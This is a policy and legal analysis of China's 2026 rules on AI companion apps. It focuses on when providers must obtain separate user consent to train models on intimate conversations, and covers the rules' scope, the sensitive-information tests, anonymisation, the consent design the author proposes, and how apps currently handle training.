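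A randomised trial provides contrary evidence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some participants to a companion chatbot and others to word games. After the study ended, 14 of the 65 people in the chatbot group kept using the chatbot, while 40 of the 65 in the games group kept playing. Companion chatbots don't seem to hook people who are assigned to them at random. The trial is less informative about people who seek out and pay for a companion, and these people supply most of the intimate data.

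The Measures address these risks only partly. Article 8 prohibits excessive flattery that induces emotional dependence and damages users' real relationships, and Article 10 forbids providers from making dependence a goal of the service. Neither article bans training on session length or retention. A provider can say it is optimising for satisfaction, as MiniMax does, so an inspector would need to examine the model's behaviour as well as the provider's stated goal.

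### Collection that the Measures require

Companion apps collect some data because the Measures require it. Article 12 requires providers to have users register and supply their age, a guardian or emergency contact, and other necessary information, according to City-Yuwa's translation. The CAC's draft required contact details at registration only from minors and older people. Under the final rule, providers therefore collect more from other adults, including the phone numbers of friends and relatives who may never have used the app.

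When Beijing Daily tried the companion app MoMood, adults had to enter their name, national identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Xingye requested a guardian's name, identity number and phone number in its mode for minors. Article 12 doesn't mention identity numbers, but they give providers a stronger age check than relying on users to state their own age. They also make a leak more serious, because the chats are tied to a named person rather than just a nickname.

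Article 13 requires providers to identify safety risks to users while protecting their privacy. If a provider finds that a user has extreme mood swings, the companion must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user faces a serious financial loss or clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact the guardian or emergency contact. In practice, the provider's software has to scan every message to detect these cases.

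Article 14 also requires providers to identify minors by effective means. A provider might check identity documents or estimate age from how someone writes, and the second method would require more analysis of conversations. Providers must also be able to give guardians a summary of a child's use. Article 18 requires them to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, so they need to record session length for safety as well as business reasons.

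The draft required more emotional monitoring than the Measures do. Providers had to be able to recognise a user's state and assess their emotions and degree of dependence on the service. Read literally, this meant assessing every user, including those in an ordinary mood. The Measures drop that general duty and focus on extreme states. They still require a warning when a provider finds signs of excessive dependence, so some monitoring of dependence remains. But a provider can now reasonably argue that it doesn't need a running emotional profile of each user, which is a gain for privacy.

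Without such duties, some companies monitor very little. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, covers four services between July and September 2025. Chub AI did not detect messages about self-harm at all. Nomi detected requests for certain harmful images and kept the details for later safety testing, which created another store of user data. Character.AI told the regulator that it had introduced or planned to introduce sentiment analysis, which classifies the emotional tone of text.

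The Measures set no time limit for keeping emotion and risk labels and don't expressly forbid using them for other purposes. A distress score that a provider computes to meet Article 13 is much like the scores Slingshot AI used to train and test Ash. Under the PIPL's rule on changes of purpose, a provider that relied on consent for the safety check would need new consent before using the score to make its companion more engaging.

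## Deciding which services and conversations are covered

Whether a provider needs separate consent to train a model on a message depends first on whether the Measures cover the service and then on whether the message is sensitive.

### Sustained emotional interaction

Article 2 of the Measures applies to services that simulate a person and provide sustained emotional interaction. In City-Yuwa's translation, such interaction includes emotional care, companionship and support, through text, images, audio or video. The article then names five kinds of service that fall outside the rules if they don't involve sustained emotional interaction:

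- customer service
- question answering
- work assistants
- learning and education
- scientific research

Whether a service meets the condition matters more than whether its category is on the list. A tutoring app whose character remembers a student's worries and comforts her every evening isn't exempt from the rules just because its provider calls it educational.

The Measures don't define "sustained". Duan and colleagues at Han Kun use the term to distinguish long-term companionship from a one-off customer service chat. That settles the easy cases, but it is less clear whether the Measures cover a conversation with someone in distress who talks to a chatbot for three hours one night and never returns.

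Dong and Wang, who criticised the definition as too abstract, suggest looking at four factors:

- whether the system has continuous, many-turn exchanges with the same user
- whether it adapts its replies to that user's history or preferences
- whether the conversation goes beyond a task into comfort or companionship
- whether the main purpose is a relationship rather than getting something done

They don't require all four or specify how many are enough. The three-hour conversation would meet the first and third, so a regulator using this list could decide either way.

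The draft's scope was wider than the final text's. Its Article 2 covered any product or service that simulated human traits and interacted emotionally with people, without the word "sustained" or the exclusions. Mayer Brown took it to include personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots. Singer and Sheehan found support for a wide reading in the draft's extra duties for "emotional companionship services", which suggest that the other duties applied to a larger group. 贾 and 龙 had warned in January that "emotional interaction" might need clarifying. The final text still explains the emotional element only through examples.

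The service must also be open to the public in mainland China. Latham & Watkins conclude that the Measures probably don't cover internal tools and research systems. They think providers based abroad are probably also excluded, because the Measures don't mention them, while the 2023 regulation on generative AI does. 贾 and 龙 interpret almost the same phrase in the draft as describing where the public is, not where the provider is, which would include providers abroad. Their reading fits the wording better, so a foreign company with many users in China would be taking a risk if it assumed it was exempt because the Measures don't mention foreign providers.

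It can also be unclear which company is the provider. The maker of a small companion app often rents its language model from a larger company. The draft defined a provider as an organisation or individual that uses AI to provide these services, but the final text does not define the term. Dong and Wang point out that the article on training data mentions pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, which could suggest that the rules also cover the company that supplies the model. They argue that this company should have only general duties unless it knew, or should have known, that its model was being used for a companion.

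### Hong Yanqing's test and the missing standard

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of the standards committee TC260, made a more technical proposal while the draft was under revision. As Singer and Sheehan summarise it, he proposed three criteria:

1. The AI has an emotion recognition capability that is currently active.
2. The results of that recognition affect the model's output.
3. The model shows a "structured empathetic style".

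A dialogue that meets any two of these criteria would count as emotional interaction. An airline's chatbot that detects a customer's anger about a lost suitcase and apologises more warmly meets the first two, so the draft could have covered it. The Measures also require the interaction to be sustained, which would normally exclude the chatbot.

This test is harder to apply to companion apps, because a modern language model can respond to sadness without separate software for recognising emotions. If the first criterion requires separate software, a simple companion app meets only the third and is not covered. If the model's ordinary understanding of language is enough, almost every chatbot meets the first two criteria whenever a user sounds upset.

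The stricter reading would also create a bad incentive. Article 13 requires companion providers to notice extreme distress, but a provider that switched off its distress detector might then meet fewer than two criteria and no longer be subject to that requirement.

A technical standard could settle these points, but none was available to providers by late November 2026. TC260 had asked for submissions by February. On 15 July, the day the Measures took effect, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told Economic Information Daily that supporting standards were among the next steps. In November, Ma Yufei wrote that the only mandatory national standard for these services was GB 45438-2025, which covers labelling AI-generated content. Separate standards dealt with emotional computing, data security and recommendation algorithms, but nobody had combined them into one for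 companions. Neither Fan nor Ma mentioned the progress of the TC260 project.

In July, TC260 published a draft standard on a similar-sounding subject, AI agent interaction. According to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026), it covers how AI agents interact with one another and with external tools, including identity checks and access control. It won't help a provider decide whether a conversation is emotional.

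Even a finished companion standard might not be binding. Recommended national standards are voluntary, and Ma notes that courts usually use them to judge how much care a company should take, rather than treating them as duties in themselves.

### General assistants used as confidants

Suppose a man uses a general assistant for spreadsheets. After his wife leaves him, he starts talking to it every night. The provider never offered him a companion, and he never gave the assistant a name.

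On one reading, a work assistant stays outside the Measures even when a user confides in it, because Article 2 is about what the company provides. On the other reading, the exclusion for work assistants does not apply, because this assistant does involve sustained emotional interaction.

Article 22 suggests an intermediate position. It requires a provider to carry out a safety assessment when it adds companion features, and Latham & Watkins reads this as including features added to an existing service. A general product can therefore come under the rules because of one of its parts. The companies that withdrew custom characters from their general assistants last summer may have had this in mind.

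Dong and Wang propose rewriting Article 2 to cover services whose main function or feature is to build, maintain or strengthen a lasting emotional relationship. This wording would probably exclude the man's assistant. They also describe New York's law, whose criteria are personalised memory, emotional exchanges started by the system, and continuity between conversations. The assistant meets all three if it remembers the separation and asks him the next evening, unprompted, how he is coping.

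Such features are probably the most workable test for China's Article 2 as well, because the provider chooses them and an inspector can check them without reading anyone's chats. But the provider's knowledge should count too. If it knows from its usage figures that hundreds of thousands of people talk to the assistant about their feelings every night, and it adjusts the assistant to keep them talking, it can hardly claim to provide only a work tool.

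Singer and Sheehan suggested regulating a type of behaviour rather than a type of product. The rules would then cover the man's late-night conversations but not his spreadsheet questions. This matches the risk more closely, but software would have to examine every conversation to find out whether the rules applied. The provider would also need to track which duties applied to which parts of a single thread.

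Ma would impose heavier duties on more human-like services, judged by the strength of the service's persona, how far it caters to the user's emotions, how strongly its design encourages people to return, and how continuous the interaction is. The exact boundary of coverage would then matter less. Article 3 of the Measures already calls for graded supervision, but the Measures set no grades of this kind.

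Until the regulator gives guidance, a company with a borderline product could put its companion features in a separate part of the app with its own data store and apply Article 16 to everything in that store. If characters, memory and ordinary questions share one thread, it would be safer to treat the whole thread as interaction data under the Measures.

### The legal test for sensitive conversations

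Under PIPL Article 28, a message is sensitive if it reveals something on the law's list of examples, such as a health condition, or if it meets the general test of likely harm to dignity, safety or property. A national standard, GB/T 45574-2025, has given more detailed guidance since November 2025. Its health category covers physical and psychological illness, including symptoms and medical history. It also names types of information that the PIPL doesn't, including sexual orientation, sexual life, precise location, criminal records and intimate images. The standard is recommended, not mandatory (hence the "T" in its number), but a provider would find it hard to justify ignoring it.

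An earlier standard on personal information, GB/T 35273-2020, listed marital history and the content of communications as sensitive. If a chat with an AI counts as a communication, nearly every companion conversation would have been sensitive under that standard. The 2025 list includes neither category, which makes it harder to argue that a companion chat is sensitive simply because it is private.

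### Feelings, sex and relationships

Everyday feelings are usually not sensitive information. "I'm lonely tonight" reveals something personal, but leaking it would seldom cause the kind of harm the PIPL describes.

A message can count as health information even if it doesn't mention a diagnosis. A user who writes that she hasn't slept properly for a month and keeps thinking about dying is describing symptoms and a serious risk. Dong and Wang note that a person's mental condition is usually both private and sensitive. They were discussing formal assessments of vulnerable users, so their remark more clearly supports protecting signs of illness than protecting every mention of a bad mood.

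Sexual life is a clearer case because the 2025 standard lists it. A provider that checked only the PIPL's examples might miss it, although details of someone's sex life would probably meet the general test anyway.

Relationship trouble has no category of its own, so whether it counts as sensitive information depends on the details. An argument about the washing-up is ordinary information. An affair is probably sensitive, because a leak could damage the user's reputation, which TC260's 2024 guide on identifying sensitive information gives as an example of harm to dignity. A woman's plan to leave a violent husband is probably sensitive too, because she could be killed if it leaked.

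The provider's conclusions about a user can be sensitive too. A score that marks her as probably depressed is information about her health, even if she never mentioned depression. A wrong score can also harm her, because an employer or insurer that saw it might believe it. The PIPL's general rules on sensitive information apply to such a score even if it isn't "interaction data" under Article 16.

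Cui Jingzi argues for broader protection. She says users who confide something out of trust don't automatically authorise the provider to train models on it or use it for marketing, and that providers should separate these uses from what the service needs to work. Her argument depends on why the user spoke, not on the subject, so it would cover a conversation about the washing-up as well as one about an affair. Her position is closer to the draft than to the clause the agencies adopted.

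The words "the user's" in Article 16 leave another gap. If a user writes that her sister has schizophrenia, the diagnosis is her sister's sensitive information, and the training clause doesn't clearly cover it. The PIPL protects the sister, but she has no account with the app and probably doesn't know the conversation took place, so the provider has no practical way to ask for her consent. Leaving such messages out of training is the safest choice.

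Role-play makes it harder to identify health information about the user. Someone who writes "I have six weeks to live" may be playing a dying knight. Invented facts about a character aren't the user's health information, but people also use characters to talk about themselves, and software can't reliably tell which they are doing.

### One message or the whole history

Article 16 doesn't specify whether a provider should judge a single message, a conversation or a user's entire history, and the choice changes the result.

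Judging messages one at a time misses sensitive information that emerges only when they are read together. For example, a user writes "It's back." The companion asks what she means, and she answers "The lump." Neither of her messages states that she has cancer, but anyone who reads both will suspect it. The 2025 standard supports assessing messages together, because it tells organisations to consider whether several ordinary pieces of information become sensitive when combined.

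Judging the whole history has the opposite problem of covering too much. After a year, almost every user will have mentioned an illness, a debt or something about sex. If one such message made the entire history sensitive, providers would need separate consent to train on nearly everything, a requirement the agencies removed from the draft.

The most sensible unit to assess is probably the training example, meaning everything the provider feeds into the model together. For a companion, this is usually a stretch of conversation followed by a reply. It may also include the prompt, which can contain memory notes. A goodnight message is harmless, but if its prompt includes a note that the user has stopped taking her antidepressants, the example contains health information. A provider that keeps a user code on each example should also consider what all the examples with that code reveal together.

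Sorting on this scale produces many errors. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 10 million examples, of which 2 percent are sensitive. If its software recognises 95 percent of the sensitive examples, it will miss 10,000. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the ordinary examples, the provider will set aside 490,000 that it could have used, and about 72 percent of all flagged examples will be ordinary. The provider can lower the threshold for flagging to miss fewer sensitive examples, but it will lose even more ordinary ones. A cautious company might therefore ask for consent to train on everything.

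Sorting also means processing sensitive information, because software has to analyse a message to find out whether it is about an abortion. The provider therefore needs a legal ground for this step too, and shouldn't keep the resulting labels for other purposes.

### Six messages sorted

The table applies these tests to six invented messages from users of a companion service. Each is judged alone, with no memory notes attached.

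| Message | Sensitive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The clinic rang. I'm HIV positive." | Yes | Health information is one of the PIPL's examples |
| "My boss took credit for my report again." | Probably not | It fits no category, and a leak is unlikely to do serious harm |
| "I've never enjoyed sex with my husband." | Yes | The 2025 standard names sexual life, and a leak could harm her dignity |
| "I've moved. It's Flat 502, 18 Heping Road." | Uncertain | A home address isn't among the PIPL's examples, but a leak could put some people in danger |
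| "I got full marks in maths!" (from a 13-year-old) | Yes | All personal information about a child under 14 is sensitive |
| "Goodnight, talk tomorrow." | No | It reveals almost nothing |

Small additions can change these answers. If the employee adds that he is about to report his boss for bribery, he could lose his job or face retaliation if the conversation leaked. If the woman who moved adds that her former partner is looking for her, her address is clearly sensitive. The provider has little reason to train on an exact address, so it should remove the address whether or not she adds this.

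The child's message is sensitive because of the child's age, which isn't in the text. A filter that looks only for sensitive words will miss it, so the provider has to combine its content check with what it knows about the user's age.

### Anonymisation as a way around consent

A provider could try to avoid the consent requirement by anonymising conversations before training. The PIPL doesn't cover data that nobody can link to a person, so Article 16 wouldn't require separate consent. The PIPL still covers conversations that are only de-identified.

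A provider would first remove account numbers, names, addresses and phone numbers, and then have to deal with indirect clues. "I'm the only female vet in my town and my twins were born during the flood" contains no name, but plenty of people would know who wrote it. The provider could change "vet" to "professional" and leave out the flood and the twins. Each change makes the writer harder to identify, but also makes the text less useful for teaching a companion how to respond to a particular person.

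Recent research suggests that removing identifying details alone offers little protection. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Rui Xin, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for cleaning text by checking whether the remaining details could be used to recover private information. Microsoft Azure's commercial tool for removing identifying details failed to protect 74 percent of the information in a set of medical texts. These were exam questions about patients, not companion chats, but in both, the person's story remains after the name is removed.

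Language models have also made it much cheaper to find the person behind a text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues, describes an automated attack that matches people across two collections of text. The attack uses a language model to extract clues about identity from each person's writing, and embeddings to find likely matches. A model then compares the best candidates and rejects weak ones. In the most successful test, the attack correctly matched 68 percent of users, and 90 percent of the matches it proposed were right. The best older method matched almost no users at that level of accuracy.

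Tianshi Li obtained a similar result with interview transcripts, which resemble chat logs more closely. An Anthropic chatbot had interviewed scientists about their work, and for *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews to specific publications. In some cases, this identified the scientist.

These attacks worked partly because their targets had left matching information in public. Scientists publish papers, and many of the forum users had professional profiles. A companion user's quarrel with her mother may appear nowhere else, and a short excerpt gives an attacker fewer clues than years of posts. The success rates therefore can't be assumed to hold for companion training data, although someone who already knows the user may need only one unusual detail to identify her.

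The provider can identify a user even more easily than an outside attacker can. As long as it keeps the original chat for the user to read, an employee with access to both the training set and the chat logs can search the logs for a sentence from the training set and find the user's account. It is then hard to claim that a word-for-word excerpt can't be linked to a user, however carefully the provider removed the names. The PIPL doesn't specify whose ability to identify the user counts, so a provider could argue that strict internal barriers make such a search unrealistic, but that argument is weak when the same company controls both databases.

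Stronger methods might meet the legal definition of anonymisation. A provider could train on statistics about many users, write new dialogues that keep a general pattern but none of one person's story, or use differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect the result. Xin and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the privacy risk but also made the text much less useful. Anonymisation probably won't replace consent for most intimate conversations that a provider wants to use in nearly their original form.

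## Obtaining consent to train on conversations

Anonymisation rarely works on intimate conversations, so a provider usually needs the user's separate consent to train a model on the sensitive ones. The Measures don't explain how to ask for it. The PIPL sets most of the conditions, mainly in Articles 14 to 16.

### A valid request

PIPL Article 14 sets the general standard of informed, voluntary and explicit consent. Article 15 lets users withdraw consent and requires the provider to make withdrawal convenient. Article 16 forbids a provider to refuse service to someone who says no or withdraws, unless the service needs the data to work. A request that met these conditions might read:

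> May we use your conversations about health, sex and other sensitive subjects to train the AI models behind this app? Our staff may read excerpts. Your companion will work the same way if you say no. You can change your answer at any time in Settings.

Two buttons of the same size, "Allow" and "Don't allow", would appear below the consent request, with neither preselected. A link could lead to the remaining details, such as how long the provider keeps the excerpts. PIPL Article 30 also requires the provider to explain why it needs sensitive information and how using that information affects the user.

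A request for consent has to state a specific purpose. "To improve our services" could mean fixing a crash or training a model on a user's account of her miscarriage. The civil law scholar Wang Liming, in *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题* (2022), treats a specific purpose and separate consent as joint conditions for handling sensitive information, so tapping "Allow" would not be enough if the stated purpose were vague.

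The sentence about staff is included because few users expect people to read their conversations. OpenAI has hired hundreds of contract workers to read ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, according to 快科技's *你和AI的聊天记录被人看光了！* (2026), which summarises a report by 404 Media. The reviewers can't see usernames, but OpenAI acknowledged that its process for removing personal details can miss some. They also receive a summary of ChatGPT's memory of the user, which may include a likely location. Reviewers said that most users didn't know anyone was reading. A user who would let software learn from her conversations might still refuse if she knew that people would read them.

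The app itself, not the companion character, should ask users for consent to training. A character that says "I'd understand you so much better if you let me learn from our talks" puts pressure on a lonely user that a settings screen doesn't. Article 8 of the Measures, in City-Yuwa's translation, prohibits using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights. A request from the character could break that rule and make the consent involuntary.

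A user who is asked for consent at registration can't know what she will confide six months later, so her agreement is poorly informed even if the consent screen is clear. Asking just after she has mentioned an HIV test is worse, because it shows her that software has classified the message and interrupts her when she is vulnerable. A provider could ask at a neutral moment after the first week or two, and again every year. The PIPL doesn't require this, but it would make the consent easier to defend.

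If the user refuses, the companion must still work. A provider could follow the wording of this rule and still punish refusal by switching off memory or chat history. Google stopped tying chat history to training in November 2026, when it let Gemini users keep their history while refusing training on future chats (杨, 2026, *谷歌为 Gemini 推出新隐私设置*). The setting doesn't cover feedback that users submit. A companion provider in China couldn't safely copy that exception, because a thumbs-up on a reply about depression isn't separate consent to train on the conversation. It is less clear whether a provider may offer a discount to users who agree. Article 16 of the PIPL forbids refusing service and doesn't mention price, but a large discount could make the choice less than voluntary.

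Withdrawing consent should be about as easy as giving it. Under PIPL Article 15, withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful, so it mainly stops future use, and the model may keep what it has already learned. The provider should still remove the user's conversations from any training set it hasn't used yet.

The provider also needs a record of what each user saw, what she chose and when. Zhang Li pointed out in the 法治日报 interview on companion robots that the PIPL presumes fault, so in a dispute over damages the provider has to prove that it was not at fault. A record showing only that the user agreed won't prove much without the wording she saw on the screen.

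### Ordinary conversations and the four-click switch

For conversations that aren't sensitive, the rule on training comes from the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which covers any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including companion apps. Article 7 requires a provider that trains on personal information to have the person's consent or another ground in a law or administrative regulation.

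The national standard on basic security for generative AI services allows companies to train on conversations by default if users can turn this off within four clicks of the main screen. Companies that follow the standard should also tell users clearly whether collection is on and how to stop it.

A setting that allows training by default is hard to reconcile with a law that requires explicit consent. Southern Metropolis Daily's *你发给AI看手相的图，都默认投喂模型了吗？* (2026) cites Liu Jinrui, a researcher at the China Law Society, who questions whether it is legitimate to train by default and only let users opt out. Liu argues that when a user's input is personal information, the company should in principle get consent or have some other lawful basis.

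Providers can answer in three ways. They can argue that users consented when they accepted the privacy policy and can withdraw that consent with the switch. This is the most natural defence of the standard, but it depends on treating a tap on a long document as informed consent to training. Providers can also argue that training is necessary to perform the contract, which is weak because the app can reply to users without training on their conversations. Finally, they can argue that the PIPL no longer applies because they have removed users' identities. That is true only if the data is anonymised, and many providers promise only de-identification in their policies.

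The standard is also only recommended, so it can't override the PIPL. It is best understood as a minimum for how easily users can refuse. A provider that meets the four-click limit still needs a legal ground for the training. But regulators have tolerated default training for years, and a company that follows the standard probably runs little risk over ordinary conversations.

Companies shouldn't have the same leeway with sensitive conversations. TC260's 2024 version of the standard requires separate consent, or another legal basis, before a company trains on text that contains sensitive personal information. Even before the Measures, a switch that users could reach in four clicks was therefore not enough for a conversation about a user's bipolar disorder, but many companies used a single switch for all conversations.

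### What the apps did

Southern Metropolis Daily tested AI assistants on an iPhone in late May 2026, about seven weeks before the Measures took effect. The table gives its results for six of them.

| App | Training on user input | How a user could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | On by default | A switch under privacy and permissions in the settings |
| DeepSeek | On by default | A switch under data management in the settings |
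| Yuanbao | Off by default | No action needed |
| Qwen | On by default | Contact the company |
| Kimi | On by default | No option found |
| Wenxin | On by default | No option found |

Only Yuanbao, Tencent's assistant, asked for permission first. Its privacy policy said that changing or withdrawing this permission didn't affect use of the product. Doubao and DeepSeek came closest to the standard's model. According to its help page, Doubao linked the data only to a random ID and didn't pass it to third parties. DeepSeek promised not to use the data for profiling or personalised recommendations. The newspaper didn't test these statements by the companies.

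Baidu's Wenxin went furthest in claiming rights over user data. In its rules, Baidu claimed a right to use de-identified information and to analyse its user database and exploit it commercially. It argued that nobody could identify a person from de-identified information. But the PIPL still covers de-identified data.

In a related article about people who send palm photos to chatbots for a reading, the newspaper found gaps in how several mainstream assistants explained their handling of biometric information in images and voice recordings. It said separate consent was even harder to find. Users of companion AI also send voice messages and selfies. A provider that corrects its consent screen for text but keeps training on recordings under its general terms may still break Article 16, which covers interaction data in any form.

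Moonshot's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 4 August, lets users refuse training by contacting customer service, and the company stops using their content after verifying their identity. Either Kimi's terms have changed since the newspaper's test or the newspaper missed this clause. This is better than no option, but it is a poor match for the four-click standard, because training starts by default and users must write to the company and prove their identity to refuse it.

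The policy also shows how hard it is to tell which legal ground a company relies on. It says that anyone who starts using the product has agreed to all its terms. It then says that Moonshot trains only on content that is encrypted, strictly de-identified and impossible to trace to a specific person, which would suggest that no consent was needed. A later passage lists situations where the PIPL doesn't require consent, including performance of a contract. The policy identifies voiceprints and precise location as sensitive and tells users how to avoid providing them. It makes no similar distinction for a typed message about an illness, which falls under the same training clause as a question about cooking.

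All six are general assistants. The newspaper didn't name Maoxiang, Xingye or Zhumengdao, the companion apps that attracted many users after Doubao and Qwen withdrew their characters. Beijing Daily's July test of companion apps concentrated on AI labels, payments and minors' access. Zhumengdao announced changes two days before the Measures took effect. Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) lists them as better protection of minors, stricter content review, AI labels, and stronger identity and age checks, with no mention of consent to training. Press scrutiny of consent to training has therefore been weakest for the apps that hold the most intimate conversations.

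A user can check her own app in a few minutes. She can search the privacy policy for 训练 (training), 优化模型 (optimise the model) and 去标识化 (de-identify), because the clause often appears under a heading about improving the service. She can also look in the settings for a training switch separate from the memory switch. If the app has never shown her a consent request about sensitive conversations, and the policy doesn't exclude them from training, the provider is probably either not training on them or breaking Article 16.

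### What counts as "model training"

The Measures don't define model training, but Article 11 refers to "pre-training, fine-tuning and other" data processing, so the term covers more than building a model from scratch. The most workable test is whether the provider uses the conversation to change a model's weights.

| Use of a sensitive conversation | Changes weights? | Separate consent under Article 16? |
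|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the chat model | Yes | Yes |
| Training a reward model to score replies | Yes | Probably |
| Training a classifier to detect suicide risk | Yes | Probably |
| Training a small add-on model for one user | Yes | Probably |
| Training on invented dialogues based on the conversation | Indirectly | Unclear |
| Testing a finished model on the conversation | No | Probably not |
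| Saving a memory note and retrieving it later | No | Probably not |

The suicide-risk classifier is the most awkward case. Article 13 requires providers to recognise users in danger, and training the classifier on real crisis messages would probably help it do this. But Article 16 has no exception for safety. Nobody should interrupt a suicidal user with a consent form, so a provider would have to train on messages from users who had already agreed, or on invented ones. It could also use a general language model to assess each message without training it on any. Article 16's ban doesn't cover this, because the messages are processed for safety and not used for training.

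Invented dialogues can still contain a real user's information. A provider might have a model read a woman's account of leaving a violent husband and write a new conversation on the same theme, then train only on the new text. That text may count as anonymised if it changes the details enough that nobody can connect it with her. But if it keeps details such as the shelter, her two sons and the date of the court hearing, the provider has still trained on her information.

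Testing is closer to training than the table suggests. Running a finished model on old conversations doesn't change its weights, but if engineers use the results to choose which version to release, those conversations still affect the product. Article 16, as worded, doesn't cover this use, and the PIPL's general rules on sensitive information apply instead.

Memory is the largest use of conversations that the training clause doesn't cover. 爱范儿's *ChatGPT 正在偷偷给你画像，用这段提示词让它交出来* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users. ChatGPT had saved 95.9 percent of them without an explicit request from the user, and 52 percent involved inferences about the user's psychological state. The sample was small and ChatGPT isn't a dedicated companion app, but companion app providers have even more reason to store such memories.

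Users expect a companion to remember them, but providers shouldn't treat accepting memory as consent to training. Moonshot has a separate switch for memory and lets users view what it has saved, but they have to ask customer service to stop training on their conversations. A user who turns off memory may easily believe that she has also opted out of training.

### The exception for other laws

Article 16 allows training on sensitive conversations without separate consent if "laws or administrative regulations" provide otherwise. In Chinese legal drafting, "laws" are those passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, and "administrative regulations" are those issued by the State Council. The Measures and the 2023 generative AI regulation are departmental rules, which fall into neither category.

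A provider therefore can't rely on its safety duties under Article 13 of the Measures, or on the four-click standard, to claim the exception. People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) repeats the exception in its account of the Measures but gives no example of a law that would trigger it. No Chinese statute appears to specifically permit training on private companion chats, so the exception has little practical use unless regulators accept the broad argument that the PIPL's general grounds are enough.

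A recent court document might seem to help providers. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on how courts should handle AI disputes. The lawyer You Yunting, in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子* (2026), explains its Article 6. Training a model on personal information generally doesn't infringe a person's rights if three conditions hold:

- The person made the information public, or someone else did so lawfully.
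- The use is within a reasonable scope.
- The person hasn't clearly refused.

A private chat fails the first condition because the user has disclosed her illness only to one company, through an account that other people can't open. If she posts a screenshot of the chat on Weibo, the opinion may cover the screenshot, because she has published it, but it wouldn't cover the rest of the conversation in the app. User-made characters are a closer case, because a character description that a user publishes for others to chat with is public, while her own chats with that character remain private.

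The court's explanation says developers must take more care with sensitive information, even in public posts, and leaves judges to assess the risk in each case. You thinks the court wanted to make training on public faces and voices easier but couldn't openly depart from the PIPL's requirement of separate consent. The court also pointed to people's reasonable expectations. A platform that trained on users' posts after telling them it wouldn't might exceed the reasonable scope. The same reasoning would count against a companion provider that promises a private, safe space and trains on what users say there.

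### An illustration with a million users

The effect of the three sets of rules depends on how many users refuse, how many agree and how much of the text is sensitive. Nobody has published these rates for a Chinese companion app, so the following figures are invented to show how the rules work.

Suppose an app has a million users who each produce 100 possible training examples, or 100 million in total. Five percent of users would switch training off if it were on by default. Twenty percent would agree if the app asked them plainly, and the other 75 percent would do neither. Ten percent of each user's examples are sensitive.

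| Rule | Trainable examples | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out for everything | 95 million | Everyone except the 5 percent who refuse |
| The draft | 20 million | Only the 20 percent who agree |
| The Measures | 87.5 million | 20 million from users who agree, plus 67.5 million ordinary examples from users who do neither |

The first row describes what many companies did, although the PIPL already required separate consent for sensitive information. The third row assumes that the provider asks for separate consent only for sensitive conversations and lets users opt out of training on the rest.

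If *o* is the share who opt out, *c* the share who consent and *s* the sensitive share of the text, the Measures leave this fraction trainable:

*c* + (1 − *o* − *c*)(1 − *s*)

The result would be 1 − *o*, as under opt-out, if none of the text were sensitive, and *c*, as under the draft, if all of it were. How strict the Measures are in practice therefore depends mostly on how broadly a provider interprets "sensitive". Raising the sensitive share from 10 to 40 percent cuts the trainable text from 87.5 million examples to 65 million. Lowering the consent rate from 20 to 5 percent, with the sensitive share still at 10 percent, leaves 86 million. Under the draft, the same drop in consent would have left 5 million.

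These totals assume perfect sorting. With the 5 percent error rate in each direction from the earlier sorting example, the provider would discard about 3.4 million usable examples from the 75 percent of users who did neither, and let 375,000 sensitive ones through without consent. A provider unwilling to take this risk could ask for consent to train on everything, but that would return it to the draft's 20 million.

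Sensitive examples also make up a smaller share of the data, falling from 10 percent of what users write to about 2.3 percent of what remains (2 million of 87.5 million examples). Illness, sex and abuse would therefore come up much less often in the training data than in users' conversations. The provider could give the sensitive examples more weight in training, but they would still come only from the fifth of users who agreed.

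Users who consent may not resemble those who refuse. People with the most to lose from a leak, such as a closeted gay man or a woman hiding from a former husband, have good reason to refuse. Heavy users might agree more often because they trust the companion. If the most active tenth of users wrote half of the text and agreed at twice the rate of everyone else, they would supply two-thirds of the text that the draft allowed the provider to train on. The provider would then be training its companion mainly on conversations with the people most attached to it. It is equally possible that heavy users refuse more often because they have confided more, and only a provider's own figures could show which is true.

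### California and the European Union

SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, took effect in January 2026 and contains no rule on training. It focuses on suicidal users, minors and disclosure that the companion is an AI, which fits Xin Yanyan's contrast between American intervention in extreme cases and China's broader approach. Training on companion chats falls under California's general privacy law, which lets people limit some uses of their sensitive information but doesn't generally require companies to ask adults first. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is closer to the Measures. A company can sometimes train on ordinary personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that users' rights don't outweigh, though users can object. For data on health, sex life and other special categories, it needs explicit consent or another narrow exception. Italy's data protection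 authority fined Luka, the US company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly for processing users' data without a valid legal basis, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model. China's draft would have gone further than either system by requiring separate consent for ordinary conversations as well.

### Whether providers should have to ask

The industry's main objection to the draft was that few users would agree and companies would lose data they need. Yuanbao is some evidence against this, because Tencent ran this major assistant with training off unless users turned it on. Asking first is therefore at least compatible with operating a large service. But Tencent has other sources of data, and it hasn't said how many people turned the setting on. Losing conversation data would do more harm to a small companion company with no other product.

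The amount of text may matter less than it seems. Companies usually train on a selected sample, and 20 million examples are far more than human annotators could review. For a large app, the more serious problem is probably bias in who agrees. A companion trained on few conversations about psychosis may handle the next one badly, and the user harmed may be one who had good reasons to refuse consent. Large providers can afford to pay volunteers with relevant experience or to have clinicians write examples, which could fill part of the gap.

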